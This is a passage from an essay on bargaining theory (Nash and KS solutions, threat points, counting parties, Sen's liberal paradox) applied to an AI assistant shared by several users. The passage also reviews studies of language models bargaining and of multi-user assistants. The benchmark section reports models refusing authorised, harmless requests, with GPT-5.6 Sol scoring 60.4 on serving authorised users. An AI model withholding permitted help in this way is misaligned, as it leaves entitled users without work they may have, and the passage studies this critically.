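These results matter for the $100 heating refund, where the Nash solution gave Ana only $33.33 when she was more cautious than Ben. I expect most pairs would reject that split and take $50 each. With the heating itself, Ana and Ben have no common unit that would show them that one of them got less.

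Later experiments have not settled the contest between Nash and KS. In *Focal Points and Bargaining* (1993), Ken Binmore and colleagues tried to steer bargainers towards several solutions. Moore and colleagues report that it was harder to steer people towards the utilitarian one. Noemí Navarro and Róbert Veszteg tested the axioms directly in *On the Empirical Validity of Axioms in Unstructured Bargaining* (2020). Their data supported Pareto optimality, symmetry, independence of irrelevant alternatives and monotonicity, but not independence of units. The most common agreement was an equal division, even in some cases where it left one person with less than the disagreement point. Nash and KS both predicted the agreements poorly.

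People satisfied both independence of irrelevant alternatives and monotonicity, the two axioms that divide Nash from KS. The egalitarian rule also satisfies both. It can do so because it doesn't have to be independent of units.

Bargaining in more natural settings can be much less efficient. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, report that recorded human negotiations tend to end well below the Pareto frontier. They blame habits such as fixating on the first offer and accepting an early deal instead of looking for a better one. Generative models trained on these records copy the poor results. Human agreements may therefore be a good guide to what people will accept, but poor training data for a model meant to find agreements on the frontier.

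### How language models bargain with each other

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI systems in the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everybody, but each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. If Ana values a blue chip at $0.20 and Ben values it at $0.90, both gain when she trades him one for a green chip. Each player proposes three trades, and the others accept or refuse.

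The 216 human participants played 144 games in groups of three, and each received the gains from one of their two games as a bonus. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and purpose-built Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent infers the other players' values from their decisions and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

The researchers measured success as a share of the largest total gain that would leave nobody worse off. The Bayesian agents reached 74–80%, depending on the number of colours. In the three-colour version, people reached 59% and GPT-4o 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42–45% across the versions.

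People and GPT-4o got similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and proposed trades that would lose them money more often than people did. Other copies of the same model usually accepted these generous offers, but early trades could use up chips that a player needed for a better deal later. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused.

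People could see how many chips changed hands, but not what the chips were worth to the others. They equalised what they could see, much as Roth and Malouf's subjects did with lottery tickets when prizes were secret.

A model that gives too much away could represent Ana badly if Ben's representative bargains hard. The experiment didn't test this, because each kind of player bargained only with its own kind. Its main measure was the group's total gain, which doesn't show how evenly the players shared it or whether the result was close to the Nash or KS solution. The two language models were from 2024 and had only simple prompts or one extra round of deliberation. Qian and colleagues also tried the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but these models couldn't reliably propose valid trades.

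### Can an assistant keep several people's wishes apart?

An assistant shared by several users has a different job from a bargainer, and it can fail before it reaches any question of compromise. The tests of 26 models by Yang and colleagues consist of three tasks with simulated colleagues:

- Choosing which requests to follow. A chief executive may tell the assistant to halt work on a new model while an engineer asks it to continue. The assistant has to follow the higher authority and carry out the accepted requests correctly.
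- Guarding information. The assistant can discuss a salary database with the head of human resources but not with an engineer, who may put pressure on it or falsely claim permission.
- Arranging a meeting. The assistant has to ask people when they are free and find a time that every required person can attend.

| Score out of 100 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
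| Choosing the right requests | 89.0 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 97.3 |
| Carrying them out | 92.2 | 93.1 | 89.3 | 93.4 |
| Protecting information | 98.1 | 91.1 | 99.9 | 98.6 |
| Serving authorised users | 92.9 | 84.1 | 60.4 | 73.9 |
| Arranging a valid meeting | 80.1 | 69.4 | 68.5 | 64.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol protects information almost perfectly, but partly by withholding answers from people entitled to them. Claude Sonnet 5 is more helpful to authorised users, but its privacy score falls from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, has the best average and the best meeting score, but still fails to arrange a fifth of the meetings.

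Some of these failures are Pareto-dominated outcomes. When an assistant refuses an authorised request that would harm nobody, one user is worse off and no one is better off. GPT-5.2 had a similar problem when choosing requests, finding the complete set of compatible ones in only 11% of cases. Neither the Nash nor the KS solution would help with this, because an assistant has to recognise what it can do for everybody before it can divide anything fairly.

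In a control experiment, the researchers kept the participants' schedules the same but let a single organiser speak for all of them. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in the four models tested. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 63% to 94% when the schedules were fully disclosed. So the models could often find a suitable time, but much of their difficulty came from keeping track of several people who each spoke for themselves. Most models also scored lower when some of the information was withheld until the assistant asked for it.

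The exact meeting scores depend on which model simulates the users. When the researchers used a weaker one, success fell by 3 to 28 points. The synthetic office scenarios may also differ from real workplaces, although human raters found most of a sample plausible.

Even in the meeting task, the assistant doesn't have to weigh one person's preferences against another's. If Ana and Ben can both meet at nine or eleven, either time counts as a success, even if Ana much prefers nine and Ben eleven. Yang and colleagues leave general preference aggregation to future work.

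### Where models' choices differ from the majority's

Models also favour some values over others when nobody gives them a rule. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to choose between pairs of AI responses in ten scenarios. Each pair set two of five values against each other: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. The researchers kept 1,649 participants. They also gave the same scenarios to 27 language models in 21 wordings, with the options in both orders. The main comparison uses the 23 models that answered most consistently.

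In five of the ten scenarios, fewer than half of the models' answers matched the human majority, although the paper counts only three of these as opposition. The table shows some of the largest differences.

| Response that most people preferred | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Write a satirical sketch as its author wants it | 74.4% | 30.2% |
| Put honesty before equity | 56.5% | 14.7% |
| Put autonomy before safety in a request about drones | 54.8% | 14.2% |
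| Discuss an impulsive resignation before writing the letter | 64.1% | 98.4% |
| Put honesty before autonomy when someone wants to replace chemotherapy | 61.8% | 99.1% |

Some of the human majorities are weak. In the scenario about honesty and equity, 27% of participants changed their answer when they saw the question again, and the percentages exclude them. They took longer over such questions, which suggests many of them were torn.

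Agreement of 99% with a 62% majority isn't necessarily a mistake. If everyone had to live with the same answer and had an equal stake in it, the utilitarian rule would always choose the majority's response. A random dictatorship would choose it 62% of the time. Going against the majority is harder to defend under either rule, but developers might have a reason that the survey didn't capture. For example, a sketch full of stereotypes can affect people who never asked for it. Mitic and colleagues surveyed opinions about good AI behaviour but didn't measure anyone's stake in the result.

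Users also don't usually need to share one answer. An assistant could write the sketch as Ana wants it and suggest changes to Ben's, so the models' uniform defaults may disappoint people whose wishes don't conflict. About 37% of participants put helpfulness or autonomy first, but none of the 23 models did. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 never chose autonomy in roughly 80 consistent trials each. The audit tested these models without special instructions, and it is not yet known how much a user could change their answers by asking.

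## Is a bargain between preferences a fair standard?

Even a compromise that everybody accepts can be unfair. The Nash and KS rules can produce unfair results without any calculation error, because they take as given what happens without an agreement, who the parties are, what they want, and which decisions they settle together.

### Threats and bargaining power

In a 1954 lecture, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used Nash's bargaining problem to work out a fair division of playing time between two neighbours, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* recounts. Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet, and both are free to play only during the same hour each evening. Each would rather listen to the other than have both play at once, but Luke minds the noise much more. If they both play whenever they can't agree, the Nash solution gives Luke one evening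 in fourteen, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*. Matthew gets the other thirteen largely because he minds the noise less.

A party can also gain by making disagreement worse. Suppose Ana announces that she will open every window if she and Ben can't agree, which would be worth −1 to her and −4 to him. The Nash solution moves from (7, 3.5) to (8, 3), and the KS solution from (5.83, 4.08) to (6.67, 3.67). Ana gains under both rules, and she doesn't have to carry out the threat because she and Ben reach an agreement.

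The philosopher John Rawls rejected this way of dividing things. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes him as saying that "to persons according to their threat advantage" is not the basis of political justice. Rawls also rejected political power, wealth and natural talents as its basis. He therefore judged economic arrangements against an equal division of income and wealth, not against what people happened to own.

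A defender of bargaining solutions can reply that this objection applies to real negotiations. Ana can threaten Ben, but she can't force the assistant's designers to use her threat as the disagreement point. The designers could instead start from an equal division of control, with each person choosing the programme on half of the evenings.

| What counts as disagreement | Disagreement point | Nash solution |
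|---|---|---|
| The heating stays off | (0, 0) | (7, 3.5) |
| Ana opens the windows | (−1, −4) | (8, 3) |
| Ana and Ben each control half of the evenings | (5, 3.5) | (6, 4) |
| Each gets their worst possible outcome, a burst pipe | (−10, −1) | (3, 5.5) |

With equal control as the baseline, the KS solution is also (6, 4). The choice of baseline therefore matters more here than the choice between Nash and KS.

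The disagreement point is also hard to justify. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the Nash solution to conflicts between moral theories, where nobody can observe what would happen without an agreement. They consider doing nothing, following a randomly chosen theory, and giving each theory its worst available outcome, and find no uniquely compelling choice. Using the worst outcome causes the problem in the last row of the table, where a burst pipe that nobody would choose reduces Ana's utility by more than half. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking each party's worst outcome from only the undominated options. For Ana and Ben, this returns the disagreement point to (0, 0).

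Even a fair baseline would not have satisfied Rawls. His *difference principle* permits inequality only if it benefits the worse-off group. If Ana's and Ben's units were comparable, the corresponding choice would be the egalitarian solution, (4.67, 4.67). Moving to the Nash solution would raise Ana's utility by 2.33 and lower Ben's by 1.17, leaving him worse off than Ana.

Rawls also proposed a thought experiment that removes threats. As Binmore (2007) describes it, people agree on the rules of their society without knowing which position they will occupy. Someone who might be either Ana or Ben has no reason to favour either one's threats. But to choose between rules, this person has to compare Ana's life with Ben's. The Nash and KS solutions were attractive partly because they avoid such comparisons.

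### Should power count for more?

Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Gains from trade* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that bargaining solutions take too little account of power. In his example, a galactic republic meets a slug that may own one leaf. A rule that puts their utilities on a common scale without accounting for power could give much of the galaxy's output to the slug, and the republic would refuse the deal.

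Armstrong's alternative sets each party's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and to 1 at what it would get if it controlled the other party's decisions, then maximises the sum of the two utilities. Controlling the slug would bring the republic only a leaf, so a leaf counts as 1 for the republic. Controlling the republic would bring the slug a galaxy, so a galaxy counts as 1 for the slug. Almost anything the republic wants therefore outweighs almost anything the slug wants.

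This solves a problem that the Nash solution mostly doesn't have. If the republic keeps all its resources when talks fail, the Nash solution can't make it give up more than the leaf is worth to it. Armstrong's rule offers no such protection, as his readers pointed out. Suppose Alice brings $51 and Carol brings $49, and both value every dollar equally. The most Alice could gain is Carol's $49, and the most Carol could gain is Alice's $51. The rule counts each of these gains as 1, so a dollar counts slightly more when Alice gets it, and she receives all $100. If Carol had brought $52, she would have received everything.

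Armstrong replied that the rule could exclude deals that leave anyone worse off than the disagreement point. He preferred to allow them, because people who don't know whom they will meet can expect to gain more from favourable deals than they lose from unfavourable ones. But most people have some idea whether they are usually the stronger or the weaker party, so the weaker ones have little reason to accept this argument.

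There is still a practical reason to consider power. Suppose Ben could move into a friend's spare room, which is worth 5 to him. If the assistant ignores this and insists on (7, 3.5), he will leave, and Ana will get 0 while he gets 5. With (0, 5) as the baseline, the Nash solution would give them (2, 6), which is better for both than Ben leaving. A baseline that ignores people's real alternatives may be fairer, but it works only if they can't leave or have agreed to stay.

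An AI can take Ben's spare room into account without rewarding Ana's threat about the windows. Eliezer Yudkowsky's forum post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes a rule for agents that negotiate for themselves. An agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. Suppose the fair deal is (12, 12) and each side gets 8 if they don't agree. The first agent should refuse (9, 14), because accepting it would reward the other side for demanding too much. It can accept (10, 11), which leaves room for agreement with someone who honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair.

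This resistance to exploitation can lead to an outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier. In a variation Armstrong suggested, each side gets the share that the other side considers fair for it. If Ana's representative thinks the Nash solution is fair and Ben's thinks the KS solution is, they end up with (5.83, 3.5), although (5.83, 4.08) was available. A single assistant serving both people can avoid this waste if they have agreed on one rule beforehand.

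### Who counts as a party?

If the designers count Ben's side as two parties with the same preferences, the Nash rule maximises Ana's gain times the square of Ben's, and the Nash solution moves from (7, 3.5) to about (4.67, 4.67). The KS solution doesn't move, because a copy of Ben gets the same share of its maximum as Ben does.

| Parties on Ben's side | Nash: Ana, each Ben | KS: Ana, each Ben |
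|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 3.5 | 5.83, 4.08 |
| 2 | 4.67, 4.67 | 5.83, 4.08 |
| 9 | 1.4, 6.3 | 5.83, 4.08 |
| 99 | 0.14, 6.93 | 5.83, 4.08 |

Whether the Nash rule's response is right depends on what the extra entries represent. If Ben has opened a second account, he shouldn't gain from it. But if eight people with his tastes have moved in, it seems reasonable for nine people's comfort to outweigh one person's. Under the KS solution, Ana would keep 58.3% of her maximum even against 99 others. Duplicate entries don't affect the KS solution because it ignores how many people want the same thing, which most people would consider relevant to a fair decision.

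The Nash result also depends on whom designers count as a party. Suppose 60 residents of a building have Ana's preferences and 40 have Ben's. If each resident is a party, the Nash solution is to always run B, worth (8, 3). If each camp is a party, the solution is (7, 3.5). A country, a company or a religious community could count as one party or as thousands.

The weighted Nash rule can at least remove the effect of duplicates. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that replacing one party with two identical copies changes nothing if the copies split the original weight. Ben's second account would then take half the weight of his first, while a real newcomer could bring a new weight. Somebody still has to decide whether people, households or countries should have equal weight. For decisions that affect individuals directly, equal weight per person seems the easiest starting point to defend,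 although it lets a large majority leave a small minority with very little.

A bargaining solution needs a fixed list of parties, but sometimes the decision itself determines who the parties will be. Pivato gives the example of a gene therapy campaign that would prevent depression in a fifth of future people. People's personalities and preferences would differ depending on whether the campaign went ahead. Bargaining only among people alive today leaves out those whom the choice affects most, but which future people would exist depends on the policy chosen.

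### Preferences that may not deserve weight

Suppose Ana's warmth is worth 8 to her under both A and B, and her remaining 2 units under A come from knowing that Ben is uncomfortable. Without this spite, A would be worth 8 to her, and the KS solution would shift against her just as it did when the boiler could no longer run A. Her spite gains her 0.74 units, all from extra evenings of B. It doesn't change the Nash solution in this case. But if Ana resented Ben's cool evenings so much that they were worse for her than no heating, she would gain under the Nash rule by honestly reporting a spiteful preference, just as she gained earlier by lying.

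People may also want too little for themselves. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum warned that preferences adapt to what people can get. If Ben has resigned himself after years of losing arguments and now values B at 4 instead of 3, the Nash solution no longer gives him any cool evenings.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that such problems are a reason to stop treating preferences as the target. Preferences can be evidence of what people value, but they mean different things in different settings. If asked, most users may say they would enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories. Those answers measure enjoyment, and users might answer differently if they also considered the law and the writers. The researchers suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto, which counting users' preferences would not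 give them.

Their *contractualist* alternative bases standards on what people could agree to. The people affected by an AI system would negotiate norms for its role. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would serve its user without harming others or manipulating the user's values. The researchers argue that people can agree on norms like these more easily than on a ranking of every outcome. Norms are also easier for an AI to learn than everyone's preferences. If no agreement is possible and the systems do little harm to outsiders, each group can use its own system.

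Ana and Ben might agree that the assistant must ignore spite, must never let the flat become dangerously cold, and must explain its choices to both of them. These norms would prevent some serious failures of bargaining, but they permit B every evening, the Nash lottery and the KS lottery, so they don't settle the original dispute. Ana and Ben could also have conflicting preferences about the norms. For example, she might propose that whoever feels the cold most should decide, while he might propose saving energy.

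A defender of aggregation could therefore use norms to decide which preferences count, and a bargaining rule to choose among the remaining options. Designers could remove Ana's spite and correct Ben's mistaken beliefs before calculating anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that aiming for informed preferences helps when people are mistaken about facts. But they object that this aim gives no answer when someone's values have really changed, because neither the old nor the new preferences are better informed. In Ben's case, the assistant would have to judge whether he has learned to enjoy warmth or has given up.

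The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that an agreement may be fair if everybody gains relative to a fair starting position. That is close to a bargaining solution with a carefully chosen baseline. They lean towards a stronger condition, that each person must receive a justification nobody could reasonably reject. Designers would then have to defend the weights and the baseline as well as the final lottery. This condition is more useful for testing the inputs to a bargain than its exact result, since a reasonable person could accept either (7, 3.5) or (5.83, 4.08).

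### When rights conflict with what everybody wants

Norms often include rights, which can conflict with Pareto optimality. Sen proved in 1970 that no method of ranking outcomes can always respect both unanimous preferences and each person's right to decide certain private matters. Suppose Ana and Ben may each choose the colour of their own bedroom. Each gains 1 unit of utility if their own room is pink and 3 if the other's room is white.

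| Ana's room | Ben's room | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | Pink | 1 | 1 |
| White | White | 3 | 3 |
| Pink | White | 4 | 0 |
| White | Pink | 0 | 4 |

If Ben's room is white, Ana's right to decide about her own room puts a pink room for her and a white one for Ben above two white rooms. Ben's right to decide about his own room then puts two pink rooms above that. But both of them prefer two white rooms to two pink ones, so the ranking is circular.

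One response is to use the outcome when both people exercise their rights as the disagreement point. Ana and Ben would start from two pink rooms, at (1, 1), and the Nash solution would be two white rooms, at (3, 3). Each would give up a right in exchange for something they value more. Another response is to ignore preferences about other people's bedrooms, which makes two pink rooms best for both. The first approach suits rights that people may trade, such as a turn at controlling the heating, but it is less suitable for rights that should protect people from pressure to trade them.

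Reddy discusses what this means for AI in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*. Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit propose that AI systems should fall back on fundamental rights where society disagrees. Abhilash Mishra uses Sen's theorem to argue that one system can't both respect the rights of many users and remain Pareto efficient, so developers should build smaller systems for like-minded groups. The conflict arises only when people care about each other's private choices, as Ana and Ben do here, so the theorem doesn't show that it arises in every population. Separate systems would not stop people from caring about each other's choices.

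### One decision at a time, or all together?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found that combining separate decisions into one package can change the Nash solution. In their example, Jenny gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. The theories conflict on both decisions, but the stakes are much higher for the donation under the utilitarian theory and for the killing under common-sense morality.

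| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny applies the Nash rule to each decision separately, with each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point, she tosses a coin both times. The expected result is (0, 0). If she treats the decisions as one package, she lets two people die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, for a result of (9, 9).

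Ana and Ben's daytime settings have the same structure, since both did better when each got their way on the kind of decision they cared about more. Packages let people give way on things they care about less, and no one has to compare their utilities.

But a package can also make an unrelated benefit count against someone. Suppose the assistant can order Ben a music subscription worth 3 to him, which Ana doesn't mind. If the assistant settles the subscription separately, Ben gets it and the heating follows the usual Nash lottery, for a total of (7, 6.5). If it bargains over both together, with neither as the disagreement point, the solution is B plus the subscription, worth (8, 6), and Ben loses his cool evenings because he gained the subscription.

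No size of package is obviously right. The largest would include every decision the assistant will ever make, which nobody can list in advance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious defect, because any smaller package is arbitrary and may give a different answer. A weighted sum with fixed weights avoids the problem when the value of one decision doesn't depend on the others. For a household, a season of heating may be a sensible package, but the designers should choose the package before anyone knows whom it will favour.

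### Keeping extreme views in check

The Nash rule can limit the influence of a party or theory whose claimed stakes are enormous. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't suffer. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so even a tiny chance that they suffer could lead her to spend nearly all her time and money helping them if she maximises expected moral value. Many people would call this fanatical, although Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether it is a mistake.

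Suppose Heiyau gives 1% credence to the theory that favours insects and 99% to one that favours another cause. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome and value is proportional to money, the weighted Nash rule gives insects 1% of her budget, however many insects there are. The number of insects doesn't matter because the rule's result doesn't depend on the units in which each theory measures value. For the same reason, Ben can't get more cool evenings by multiplying all his numbers.

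Greaves and Cotton-Barratt still tentatively prefer maximising expected moral value, at least in one version that puts the theories on a common scale. Besides the problem of packages, they object that the Nash rule treats splitting a charitable budget between causes as no better than tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets all of it. Their verdict doesn't carry over directly to people, because ignoring a moral theory doesn't wrong it, while Ben can complain if the assistant always serves Ana. Fairness is therefore a stronger reason for bargaining between people than between theories.

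The protection against extreme views also depends on the baseline. Suppose that, according to the theory with 99% credence, funding its own cause is only 1 unit better than helping insects, but disagreement is 99 units worse than helping insects. If disagreement is no worse than funding the other cause under the insect theory, the Nash rule gives the entire budget to insects. A group of people with 1% of the weight could likewise get its way if deadlock would do it no harm but be a disaster for everybody else.
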